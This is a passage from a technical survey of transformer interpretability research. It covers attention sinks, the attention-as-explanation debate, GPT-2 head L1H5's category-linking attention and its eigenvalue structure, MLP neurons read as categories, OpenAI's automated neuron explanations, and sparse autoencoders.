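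Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found a head in Google's Gemma 7B that works much like this. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token, which has the smallest value vector in their example. They argue that sinks also keep a deep model from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too alike. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a text, the vectors at other positions changed much more if they had first removed the token that marks the beginning of the text. This supports their account, although removing a token the model normally relies on may disturb it in other ways too.

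Sinks are just as prominent in much larger models. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of attention in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token for a typical prompt. Sinks are also hard to remove by changing a model's design. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when developers experimented with giving each head a separate place to put unused attention, several heads still used the first token.

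It was therefore reasonable for Vig and Belinkov to leave out the first token, but doing so makes the remaining weights harder to judge. A noun with a weight of 0.03 may supply most of a head's output if the other 0.97 falls on a token with a tiny value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes much the same correction as Elhage and colleagues, based on the length of each vector after weighting. Sinks may also carry some information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that, in models that process both images and text, the sink carries general information that affects the output.

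### The dispute over attention as explanation

While Vig and Belinkov were working on GPT-2, other researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then use a single attention step to combine the results. One network classified a film review containing the words "what a waste of time" as negative, with most of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace kept everything else fixed and found a different set of attention weights that moved the focus to "was". The output stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 positive.

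Jain and Wallace could do this for many texts. They also compared attention with two estimates of each word's importance, one of which they got by removing the word and measuring how much the output changed. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and this estimate was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much better in a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention step. They suspected that in the more complex network, the vector at each word also contains information from the other words, so a weight on "waste" may reflect those words too. GPT-2 has the same problem in every layer after the first.

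Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original model's predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, though their weights differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's had.

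They then gave both sets of weights to a simple model that sees each word on its own. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights, unlike the alternative ones, were therefore higher for words that help to classify a review. On some news texts, replacing the original model's attention with equal weights only lowered its score from 0.964 to 0.960, so the weights could explain very little there.

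The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that different weights can lead to the same prediction, and Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several good explanations. Attention's value as an explanation depends largely on whether an explanation only has to be plausible to a reader or must also be faithful to how the model reached its output. An attention map with a clear grammatical pattern is plausible, but L4H11 shows that such a map may not be faithful.

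This dispute mostly concerned simple classifiers with one attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, so its numbers do not carry over directly to GPT-2. But a causal test is at least as necessary in a model with many heads, because the heads can compensate for each other. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how researchers turned from drawing attention maps to ablating heads. These researchers found heads with specialised functions, and they could also remove most heads without a catastrophic loss of performance.

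### Training the same model again

All of Vig and Belinkov's results come from a single training run. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when training is repeated from different random starting weights. They tested 26 GPT-2-style designs with 2 to 12 layers, training 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each version of GPT-2 small.

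For each head in one copy of a model, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention maps on 100 short texts. A score of 1 means that every other copy has a perfect match. In a model with eight layers, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The models with 8 and 12 layers were least stable around the middle, and scores were even lower on longer texts.

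Even 0.70 may be too high. The score compares whole maps, so heads that mostly attend to the first token look alike whatever else they do. If two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the first token and the remaining 0.1 on a different word from each other, their similarity at that position is still 0.99.

The residual stream was much more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured its stability with a different score, which ignores rotations of the vectors, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, copies of a model seem to arrive at similar internal states through different arrangements of heads. Training with the AdamW optimizer made the heads of the deeper models considerably more stable, with almost no effect on performance.

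*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) studied previous-token heads in several training runs of Pythia, a family of openly available models. The heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but in different places in the model from run to run. If OpenAI trained GPT-2 small again, some head would probably attend to the previous token as L4H11 does, perhaps in another layer. It is much less clear whether some head would also give nouns 43% of its remaining attention. If a model represents the category of nouns consistently across training runs, the residual stream is a better place to look for that representation than any particular head.

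### From a pattern to a category

To show that a head links two categories, one has to know both which part of speech its attention comes from and which it goes to. Vig and Belinkov measured these separately, so their totals cannot show whether L9H0 connects nouns with verbs, with other nouns or with everything. They also found that heads specialised less in the parts of speech that attention comes from. Only 7 of the 16 parts of speech sent more than double the average share of attention in any head.

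Vig and Belinkov's examples come closer to showing that heads associate categories. For each head, they ranked all 100,000 sentences by the largest single attention weight and read the top ones. L11H2 attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", probably to help predict the state or country that comes next. L10H10 attends from an unfinished acronym to the part of the phrase that supplies its next letters. After the tokens for "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AM", it attends to "Safety", and the next token is "SA". Both patterns hold across many different words, as they should if the heads associate categories. But the top-ranked sentences show only what a head responds to most strongly, and Vig and Belinkov found that most heads responded to several kinds of pattern.

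An attention map can therefore show that a head's weights vary with the kind of word, which helps identify heads worth testing. Other tests are needed to find out whether the category itself or something that usually goes with it sets the weight, and whether the model uses the result. For L11H2, a substitution test would replace "Marietta" with another town and then with a word such as "March". Ablating the head would show whether "Georgia" becomes less likely without it.

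## A GPT-2 head that links words of the same category

Head L1H5 of GPT-2 small fits the idea of associating categories better than any other head in the model. "Cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", "red" to "blue" and "green", and "Monday" to "Tuesday". Months, numbers, names and even some verbs do the same. But a word does not attend to itself or to earlier copies of itself. If no other member of its category has appeared yet, it attends to the start of the text, the default for many heads.

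Vig and Belinkov's totals showed which parts of speech a head attends to most, but not which words it connects. For L1H5, researchers have traced these connections back to the head's weights.

### Isolating the behaviour

They began with a prompt of shuffled words from a few hand-picked categories: "blue sad cat purple purple 24 blue cat purple sheep" and so on. The list has no grammar, and words from the same category appear at arbitrary distances from each other, so a head that relies on sentence structure or position would do badly on it.

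For each word, they marked the earlier words it should attend to if the head follows the pattern above. The third "purple", for example, should attend to the two earlier uses of "blue" but not to "cat", "24" or the other uses of "purple". They then scored every head in the model:

score = the average, over all words, of −ln(P)

where P is the share of a word's attention that goes to the marked targets. A word that gives them all its attention adds 0 to the total, one that gives them 0.6 adds 0.51, and one that gives them 0.05 adds 3.00, so a low score means a close match. L1H5 scored far lower than the other 143 heads. The researchers had worked out the pattern by watching L1H5, so its low score is no surprise, but the comparison does show that no other head follows the pattern nearly as well.

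Next they looked for what the head depends on. Four things feed into it: the token embeddings, the position vectors, the attention heads of layer 0 and the MLP of layer 0. They replaced each in turn with its average over the tokens and checked whether the score got worse. Averaging the position vectors or layer 0's attention made almost no difference. Only the embeddings and the MLP mattered, so the head's input for each token is roughly

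x = embedding + MLP(embedding)

This vector does not depend on the token's position or the surrounding text. L1H5 therefore associates tokens in the plain sense sceptics have in mind. The shuffled prompt may exaggerate this somewhat, because layer 0's attention has little useful context to gather in a random list. Layer 0's attention could matter more in ordinary text, for instance when the tokenizer has split an animal's name into several tokens.

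### Scores for every pair of tokens

If the head's input depends only on the token, researchers can calculate its score for any two tokens without giving the model a text. GPT-2's token list gives about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The researchers found high scores between tokens of the same category and low scores for each token with itself. The ten highest-scoring tokens for "red" are all versions of "green", "blue", "yellow" and "white", with different capitalization and spacing, rather than versions of "red" itself. Similarly, "east" does not attend to "East", "eastern" or "Eastern".

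The head can treat "red" and "Red" as the same word only because training has given these two separate tokens similar vectors.

The researchers then grouped about 3,000 common English tokens with the Leiden algorithm, which treats tokens as points in a network and looks for groups with strong internal links. The groups were coherent and easy to recognise, but they make the categories look more definite than they are because the algorithm puts each token in exactly one group. "Orange" has to be either a colour or a fruit, even though the head can give it a high score with both "red" and "apple".

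The head computes a graded similarity between vectors, and softmax uses it to divide attention among the words in the text. A loosely related word may therefore get most of the attention in one text and very little in another that also contains a more closely related word. "Category" is a good summary of the result, but the calculation has no boundaries between categories, such as a list of colours or a score at which a word starts to count as one.

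### Why a word does not attend to itself

L1H5 gives its highest average score to words whose vectors are similar but not identical, whereas a head that simply scored words by vector similarity would score the word itself highest. When the researchers plotted L1H5's average score against cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, the score peaked at about 0.95 and was lower at 1. Most pairs of tokens have a similarity between 0.6 and 0.9, so the position of the peak depends on relatively few pairs.

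The explanation is in the matrix W that the head gets by combining its query and key matrices. Before scaling, and leaving out GPT-2's bias terms, the score of a word with vector x attending to a word with vector y is xWyᵀ. Any such matrix splits into two parts:

S = (W + Wᵀ)/2 and A = (W − Wᵀ)/2, so that W = S + A

The symmetric part, S, gives the same score whether "red" attends to "blue" or "blue" to "red". The skew-symmetric part, A, gives scores of equal size and opposite sign in the two directions. It contributes nothing when a word attends to itself, because that score would have to equal its own negative. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, describes S as capturing mutual similarity and A as capturing direction.

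In L1H5, the symmetric part reproduced the whole pattern on its own. The other part produced much lower scores on actual tokens, though it is not especially small. It can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 1.35, compared with 1.86 for the symmetric part.

One can describe a symmetric matrix completely by a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors p₁, p₂ and so on, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. The score is then a sum over these directions:

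xSyᵀ = λ₁(x·p₁)(y·p₁) + λ₂(x·p₂)(y·p₂) + …

When a word attends to itself, each term in the score is an eigenvalue times a square, so a direction with a negative eigenvalue either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. If two different words have coordinates of opposite sign along that direction, the product of their coordinates is negative, and multiplying it by the negative eigenvalue raises their score.

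Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first direction separates colours from animals and has eigenvalue 1, and the second separates one colour from another and has eigenvalue −1. Let "red" be (6, 1), "blue" (6, −1) and "cat" (1, 6). All three vectors have the same length, and the cosine similarity of "red" and "blue" is 0.95. The scores for "red" are:

- with "red": 1 × 6 × 6 − 1 × 1 × 1 = 35
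- with "blue": 1 × 6 × 6 − 1 × 1 × (−1) = 37
- with "cat": 1 × 6 × 1 − 1 × 1 × 6 = 0

"Blue" scores higher than "red" because it shares the large first number and differs in the second. After division by √2 and softmax, as in the earlier example, "red" gives 0.80 of its attention to "blue", 0.20 to itself and almost none to "cat".

A head like this must have at least one negative eigenvalue. Suppose "red" (x) scores "blue" (y) above itself, and "blue" scores "red" above itself. Adding the two inequalities gives 2xSyᵀ > xSxᵀ + ySyᵀ, so (x − y)S(x − y)ᵀ is negative. If S had no negative eigenvalues, that quantity would be a sum of squares, each multiplied by a non-negative number, and so could not be negative.

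The researchers found that 33 of the 64 eigenvalues they computed for L1H5 were negative. They saw this as a structural basis for the behaviour, but the count alone explains little, since about half the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix are negative. The behaviour depends on how large the negative eigenvalues are and how far the word vectors extend in those directions. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) takes size into account by dividing the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. One head in its small transformer scored −0.65, which the paper interprets as an overall tendency to suppress attention.

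### Changing the eigenvalues

To test their explanation, the researchers multiplied all of L1H5's negative eigenvalues by a factor of 1.1, 0 or −0.5, rebuilt the matrix and recalculated the attention map. As the factor fell, each word's score with itself rose, while the links between words of the same category remained.

The same change in the two-dimensional example affects only the second eigenvalue:

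| Factor | "red" with "red" | "red" with "blue" | "red" with "cat" | Attention to "red" | Attention to "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 34.9 | 37.1 | −0.6 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 (no change) | 35 | 37 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Shrinking all the negative eigenvalues had to raise each word's score with itself, because a negative eigenvalue can only lower that score. The head still linked words of the same category, which is more informative because the algebra doesn't guarantee it. This suggests that L1H5 finds related words mainly through directions with positive eigenvalues, and uses some of the directions with negative eigenvalues to rule out the word itself.

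This is causal evidence about where the head attends. The researchers did not test whether putting the altered matrix back into GPT-2 changed its predictions, and they did not analyse the head's values or output matrix, which determine what it passes on.

### What the head contributes to predictions

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) provide some evidence on that in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. They came across the same head while studying how GPT-2 small continues a series. Their prompts placed numerals, number words or months among other words, as in short sentences about people born in successive months. They called L1H5 a "similar member" detector because numerals attended to numerals and months to months, even when the numerals were in random order. Another head, L4H4, linked months that were in order but not numerals that were out of order.

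They measured performance by how much higher the model scored the correct next item than the last item in the series. Ablating L1H5 alone reduced this difference by 14% for numerals, 38% for number words and 13% for months. So the model uses the head's output, at least when it continues a series. In that task, the output mostly supports later heads and MLP layers that compute the next item.

Their ablation method also hints at what the head passes on. They replaced its output with an average taken from prompts in which random numbers or months stood in place of the series. That average should still contain any general signal that the text includes numbers. If so, the loss came mainly from removing more specific information, such as which numbers had appeared. A head can attend to words by category and still copy something particular to each word, so L1H5's attention pattern is only partial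 evidence of abstraction. The directions that make "red" and "blue" match are shared by many colours and affect where the head attends, but whether its output then carries "colour" or "blue" is a separate question.

Lan and colleagues also found that names did not attend to other names, although the later analysis lists names among the categories. The two studies used very different prompts, and the head's apparent categories may depend on the prompts.

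### How typical the head is

L1H5 is unusual in several ways. It is in the second layer, so it receives vectors that are still close to the original embeddings. It ignores word order, so it would link "dog" and "cat" in the same way whichever had chased the other. And the researchers studied it closely because its behaviour stood out, which is a sensible way to find a head one can explain. HeadVis, a tool published in Transformer Circuits Thread, plots heads by various measures because those at the extremes are often doing something interpretable. But studying heads chosen this way reveals little about the heads in between.

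The head's reliance on the symmetric part of its matrix is also not typical of GPT-2. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) scored the combined query-key matrix of each layer in dozens of models, on a scale from −1 (fully skew-symmetric) to 1 (fully symmetric), where a large random matrix scores about 0. The median layer scored 0.51 in the standard version of BERT, 0.15 in GPT-2 small and 0.00 in Mistral 7B. They attribute the difference to BERT's training, in which, unlike in GPT-2's, any two words can serve as context for each other, which pushes the matrix towards symmetry. These scores cover whole layers, so an individual head such as L1H5 could still be much more symmetric than its neighbours.

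The broadest evidence about the other heads comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a small number of features at a time. For each of the 144 heads, the researchers read the texts that activated the ten features that depended most on that head.

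| Head | Main role suggested by its features |
|---|---|
| L0H1 | Detecting the word "of" |
| L0H5 | Finding earlier copies of the same token |
| L1H5 | Series or pairs of related items |
| L4H11 | Attending to the previous token |
| L5H1 | Induction when at least two tokens in a row match |
| L8H1 | Copying prepositions from earlier in the text |
| L10H2 | Copying digits, and completing web addresses |

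Heads in the first four layers mostly dealt with single tokens and two-word phrases. Features became more abstract in the middle of the model. Head L7H9, for example, produced features for phrases that give reasons. The last layer returned mainly to grammatical adjustments and common word pairs. Only a few heads resemble L1H5 even loosely. L8H1 comes fairly close because it picks out prepositions as a class, but it makes the model more likely to repeat the particular preposition it found.

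For 14 heads, including L1H5, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 seemed to do at least two different things, so Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the model's heads have several roles. They checked one of these heads, L10H2, by ablation. Removing it harmed both digit copying and web address completion, two tasks with little in common, more than removing any of the other 11 heads in layer 10. A single description such as "links words of the same category" would be incomplete for L10H2.

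They also tested the difference between L5H1 and its neighbour L5H5, another induction head, without the autoencoders. In real texts where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, they changed one of the matching tokens so that only one token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43.

The survey is less reliable for heads that nobody has tested in this way. Ten features are a small sample, so the 14 heads that seem to have one role may have others. The autoencoder for layer 1, which contains L1H5, preserved only 78% of what that layer's attention contributes to the model's predictions. The method also misses functions that several heads perform together. It describes what heads write to the residual stream but not what determines where they attend, while the analysis of L1H5 did almost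 the reverse. This difference probably explains why the survey associates L1H5 with series and pairs, while the study of its attention also found colours and animals.

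## Neurons in GPT-2 XL read as categories

Head L1H5 uses categories to select which earlier words to read from. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology of AI*, looked for categories in a different part of the transformer, the MLP layers. They treat each neuron of GPT-2 XL as a category of tokens, and in later papers they describe the model as building "synthetic categories" layer by layer. This is a very literal version of the idea that a model works with categories, but it doesn't involve attention heads.

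### How a neuron becomes a category

Pichat's group studied the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, each of which has 6,400 neurons. For each neuron, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation, a measure of how strongly the neuron responds to a token across many texts. They call these core-tokens and treat them as the members of the neuron's category, with a token's activation as its degree of membership. If a neuron's core-tokens include "lawsuit", "plaintiff" and "patent", its category might be "legal concepts".

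Under this definition, every neuron has a category with 100 members, even if it responds to several unrelated kinds of word. The averaging also removes the effect of context, which Pichat and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. For example, some neurons in GPT-2 XL respond when a token repeats, which would be hard to detect from a list of core-tokens. The problem is smaller in the first two layers than it would be in later ones, because the vectors there are still close to the embeddings.

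To see how coherent the categories are, they ranked each neuron's core-tokens by activation and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of adjacent tokens. The mean was 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1. Neuron 163 in layer 1, for example, gives nearly the same activation to "Library", "kinderg" (the start of "kindergarten") and "menu". They consider these similarities low because they are below 0.5, but that threshold is arbitrary. The average similarity of randomly chosen tokens would be a better baseline.

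### Priming, attention and phasing

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, proposed that three effects determine which tokens belong to a layer 1 neuron's category. They derived these effects from the standard formula for a neuron's input, Σwx + a, where x is an earlier neuron's activation, w is the weight of its connection and a is a constant.

Priming comes from x, because a token that strongly activates the earlier neurons should also activate the later one. Inter-categorical attention comes from w, because a later neuron takes more of its core-tokens from the earlier neurons with the largest weights. Phasing comes from the sum. If one earlier neuron responds to weapons and another to kitchen utensils, "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver" activate both, so they each get two contributions, while "grenade" and "spatula" each get one.

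For each of the 6,400 neurons in layer 1, the study examined its 100 core-tokens and the ten neurons in layer 0 with the largest connection weights to it. The study measured each effect with a rank correlation.

| Effect | Compared with a core-token's activation rank in layer 1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | The token's activations in the ten earlier neurons, added up | 0.94 |
| Attention | The weights of those earlier neurons that have the same core-token, added up | 0.999 |
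| Phasing | The number of earlier neurons that have the same core-token | 0.989 |

The correlations for priming and attention are less impressive than they look, because the researchers averaged over all the neurons in layer 1 at each rank from 1 to 100 before calculating them. Averaging removes most of the variation between neurons. If the correlation within each neuron were only 0.1, and the rest of the variation were independent from neuron to neuron, averaging over 6,400 neurons would raise it to about 0.99. The researchers also note that the trend is weaker in the single neurons they plotted. The evidence for phasing is better, because they also calculated the correlation within each neuron. The mean was 0.976, and the correlation was positive for 99.45% of neurons.

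The three measures also overlap. The measure of attention adds up one weight for each earlier neuron that shares a token, so it rises with the measure of phasing. In a regression, the three measures separately explained 74%, 75% and 54% of the variation in rank. These shares add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if the measures were independent. Pichat and colleagues suspected this overlap and called the regression illustrative only.

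### What the connection weights leave out

The weights in Pichat's inter-categorical attention link neurons at the same position and are fixed by training, whereas an attention head's weights link positions and change with the text. The group also uses "intra-neuronal attention" for a neuron's supposed ability to single out part of its own category. Neither term refers to what attention heads do, so an attention map would not show either one.

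GPT-2 XL has no weight matrix that directly connects the MLP neurons of one layer to those of the next. A layer 0 neuron adds its output to the residual stream, layer 1's attention heads add theirs, and layer normalization rescales the result before it reaches layer 1's MLP neurons.

The group took its connection weights from a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, reproduces the definition. If oᵢ is the vector that neuron i in layer 0 writes, nⱼ is the vector of weights with which neuron j in layer 1 reads, and g is the set of trained multipliers in the layer normalization, then

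wᵢⱼ = oᵢ · (g × nⱼ)

where g and nⱼ are multiplied entry by entry. The weight is large when one neuron writes in the direction that the other reads. This is a sensible measure of the direct path between them, but it covers only part of what the later neuron receives. Leaving out a step that centres the vector, the full input to neuron j is

(1/σ) × [Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ + r · (g × nⱼ)] + a constant

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and σ is the spread of the numbers in the stream, which varies from text to text. The vector r contains everything else in the stream, mainly the token's embedding, its position vector and the output of the attention heads in both layers. Pichat's formula omits r, as well as an indirect path in which a layer 1 head copies a layer 0 neuron's output from one position to another.

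The embedding matters most for interpreting the correlations, because two neurons may both respond to "lawsuit" by reading its embedding from the stream, without the first passing anything to the second. One could test this by ablating the ten earlier neurons and checking whether the later neuron's core-tokens change. The group's analyses use statistics about the intact model, which cannot distinguish a shared embedding from influence between neurons.

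### From one layer's categories to the next

*Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) describes how the categories of layer 0 might combine into those of layer 1. Its main example is neuron 121 in layer 1, labelled "unverified assertions". One of this neuron's strongest inputs is neuron 3721 in layer 0, labelled "legal concepts". The two share core-tokens such as "claims", "accusations" and "allegations", but neuron 121 does not take over "patent" or "defendant". The core-tokens of two other inputs, labelled "document elements" and "linguistic elements", also include "claim" and "allegedly".

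The group calls this selection clipping. *The Process of Categorical Clipping* (2025) distinguishes two cases. In the first, several earlier categories have the same tokens in common, which the paper attributes to phasing. Neuron 121 is an example. In the second, each earlier category contributes different tokens, which the paper attributes to attention in the group's sense. Neuron 1 in layer 1 seems to be an example, combining Spanish and Latin American names, words about employment and football terms, which it shares with three different earlier neurons.

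To measure the convergence, Pichat and colleagues compared 9,463 pairs of token groups that layer 1 neurons had taken from different earlier neurons. The mean cosine similarity was 0.45, which they interpret as partial convergence. They also asked GPT-4o to sort each neuron's core-tokens into five clusters, and compared 138,367 pairs of clusters from the two layers. In 99.8% of cases, the tokens in the layer 0 cluster were less similar to those in the layer 1 cluster than to one another. They take this as evidence that layer 1 divides up the tokens in a new way. However, GPT-4o had grouped related tokens together, so the same should be true of nearly any two clusters.

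Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, tested whether a token's activation indicates which part of a neuron's category it belongs to. They divided each neuron's core-tokens into five clusters, using either embedding similarity or GPT-4o, and checked whether activations differed between clusters.

| Layer | How they made the clusters | Neurons tested | Neurons with a significant difference |
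|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Embeddings | 2,194 | 21.5% |
| 1 | Embeddings | 2,192 | 31.4% |
| 0 | GPT-4o | 2,316 | 18.4% |
| 1 | GPT-4o | 1,942 | 29.9% |

Chance alone would produce about 5%, so activation seems to reflect the type of token in a minority of neurons. But the clusters overlap heavily. On average, a cluster's activation range contained 4.5 to 5.1 times as many tokens as the cluster itself. With five clusters of equal size, complete overlap would give a ratio of 5.

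Pichat and colleagues also divided the core-tokens into four equal groups by activation. In layer 0, the mean similarity within a group rose from 0.35 in the least active group to 0.39 in the most active. In layer 1, it rose from 0.38 to 0.43. They conclude that activation matches category only weakly, and only at very high activations.

Some of their evidence for even this weak match is doubtful. They numbered the five clusters in order of mean activation and then reported a large difference between the first and the last, but sorting any five small groups this way would produce a gap between the two ends. The steady rise in similarity across the four groups is better evidence because it does not have this problem.

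### OpenAI's explanations and their accuracy

OpenAI originally collected the data to automate the work of finding out what each neuron responds to. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 some text with a neuron's activation on each token and asked it for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The Decoder quotes a typical explanation: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

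OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. It reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones. Over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, though most of these neurons were not very interesting. OpenAI also warned that the explanations describe how a neuron correlates with the text, not how it affects the rest of the model.

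In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each, they generated sentences with words that fitted the explanation and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the words they responded to fitted. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence but responded to something in a sentence about Philadelphia.

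A bad explanation can get a high score because the score depends on just ten texts, five that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of texts contain "2001", there is about a 5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the score usually won't reflect the mistake. Among the 300 neurons, Huang and colleagues found almost no relation between OpenAI's score and their own measure of accuracy (correlation −0.1).

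They then tested whether the neurons affect the output in the way their explanations suggest. In one example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers set the chosen neurons to the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely followed the concept did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron was enough.

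This criticism only partly applies to Pichat's work. The group used OpenAI's measured activations rather than GPT-4's explanations, so its lists of core-tokens are as reliable as those measurements. OpenAI later found that it had run the models with a slightly different activation function, but the errors it reported for GPT-2 small were tiny. The labels are more doubtful, since GPT-4o made the clusters and nobody checked the resulting categories with Huang and colleagues' method. Huang's causal tests also make it unlikely that a single neuron is the right unit to treat as a category.

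### Why one neuron has several meanings

Many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as dogs and democracy, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual explanation, which is that a model needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so it represents each feature with a combination of neurons and uses each neuron in many combinations. This is called superposition.

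Four neurons are enough to show how it works. If each feature activates a different pair of neurons, four neurons can represent six features:

| Feature | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 and 2 |
| Democracy | 1 and 3 |
| Tennis | 1 and 4 |
| Rain | 2 and 3 |
| Banking | 2 and 4 |
| French | 3 and 4 |

Neuron 1 responds to dogs, democracy and tennis, so the pair of active neurons is needed to identify the feature. This works as long as only one feature is present. A text about dogs in French activates all four neurons, and so does a text about democracy and banking. The scheme therefore works best when most features are absent from most texts. Real models have thousands of neurons per layer, which allows far more combinations that barely interfere with each other. Geometrically, the features are nearly perpendicular directions.

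Pichat and colleagues instead describe a neuron as a space whose dimensions come from the categories of earlier neurons, with its most useful tokens where those dimensions intersect. They also cite Haider and colleagues, who found that a polysemantic neuron responds to different concepts in different ranges of activation, with little overlap. This finding is hard to reconcile with the almost complete overlap between clusters in Pichat and colleagues' own data, although Haider and colleagues used different texts and concepts.

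If superposition is the right explanation, researchers should look for the combinations instead of reading neurons one by one. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Kissane and colleagues applied to attention outputs, tries to do this. It turns a vector x of neuron activations into a longer list f of feature activations, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

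ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to make the following sum small:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity in the list, which pushes most features to zero on each token. In the example above, an autoencoder with six features could learn one for each pair of neurons, and "dogs" would have its own feature. Researchers gave an early demonstration on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, training autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. They concentrated on a set of 4,096 features, many of which were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

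That range of sizes also points to a weakness, because the method doesn't determine how many features a model has. A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so "legal language" may be one category at one size and a dozen at another. The rebuilt vector is also never exact, as with Kissane and colleagues' autoencoder for layer 1, so researchers who trace circuits through learned features have to include terms for the error. The method assumes that each feature is a single direction, which may be wrong for properties that need several dimensions. People or language models still have to name the features from the texts that activate them, so they can repeat the errors that Huang and colleagues found.

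Because of these limits, researchers have also returned to studying neurons, now in groups. Using one recent method, they traced a model's subject–verb agreement to a circuit of roughly 100 MLP neurons, which was enough to control the behaviour. They also found small sets of neurons that represent an intermediate step in answering a question, such as which state a city is in, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer. Another approach is to train models in which most weights are zero. These models have circuits that are easier to read, but they are less capable than ordinary models of the same size.

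### Do the categories match human ones?

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), an earlier paper from Pichat's group, interprets the tokens that most strongly activate a neuron as prototypes of its category. The term comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found in the 1970s that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. Most people think an orange is a better example of a fruit than a squash.

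Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared models directly with this kind of human data in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitised three classic studies, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took vectors for the same items from the embedding tables and later layers of more than 40 models, which had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. For the later layers, they put each item in a fixed prompt.

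Shani and colleagues used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured how well the clusters agreed with the human categories using a score that is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the embedding tables and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models 100 times its size.

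Word2Vec and GloVe scored about as well as the best layers of recent language models. These much older methods learn one fixed vector for each word from the words around it, and neither uses attention. Much of the category structure in a transformer could therefore come from how words are distributed in text and be present before any head links one word to another. This fits the finding that L1H5 relies on similarities already present in the vectors it receives.

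Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently the two kinds of category summarise the items. Their measure adds a cluster's complexity, in bits, to the spread of its items:

L = I(X; C) + β × (the mean squared distance of items from the centre of their cluster)

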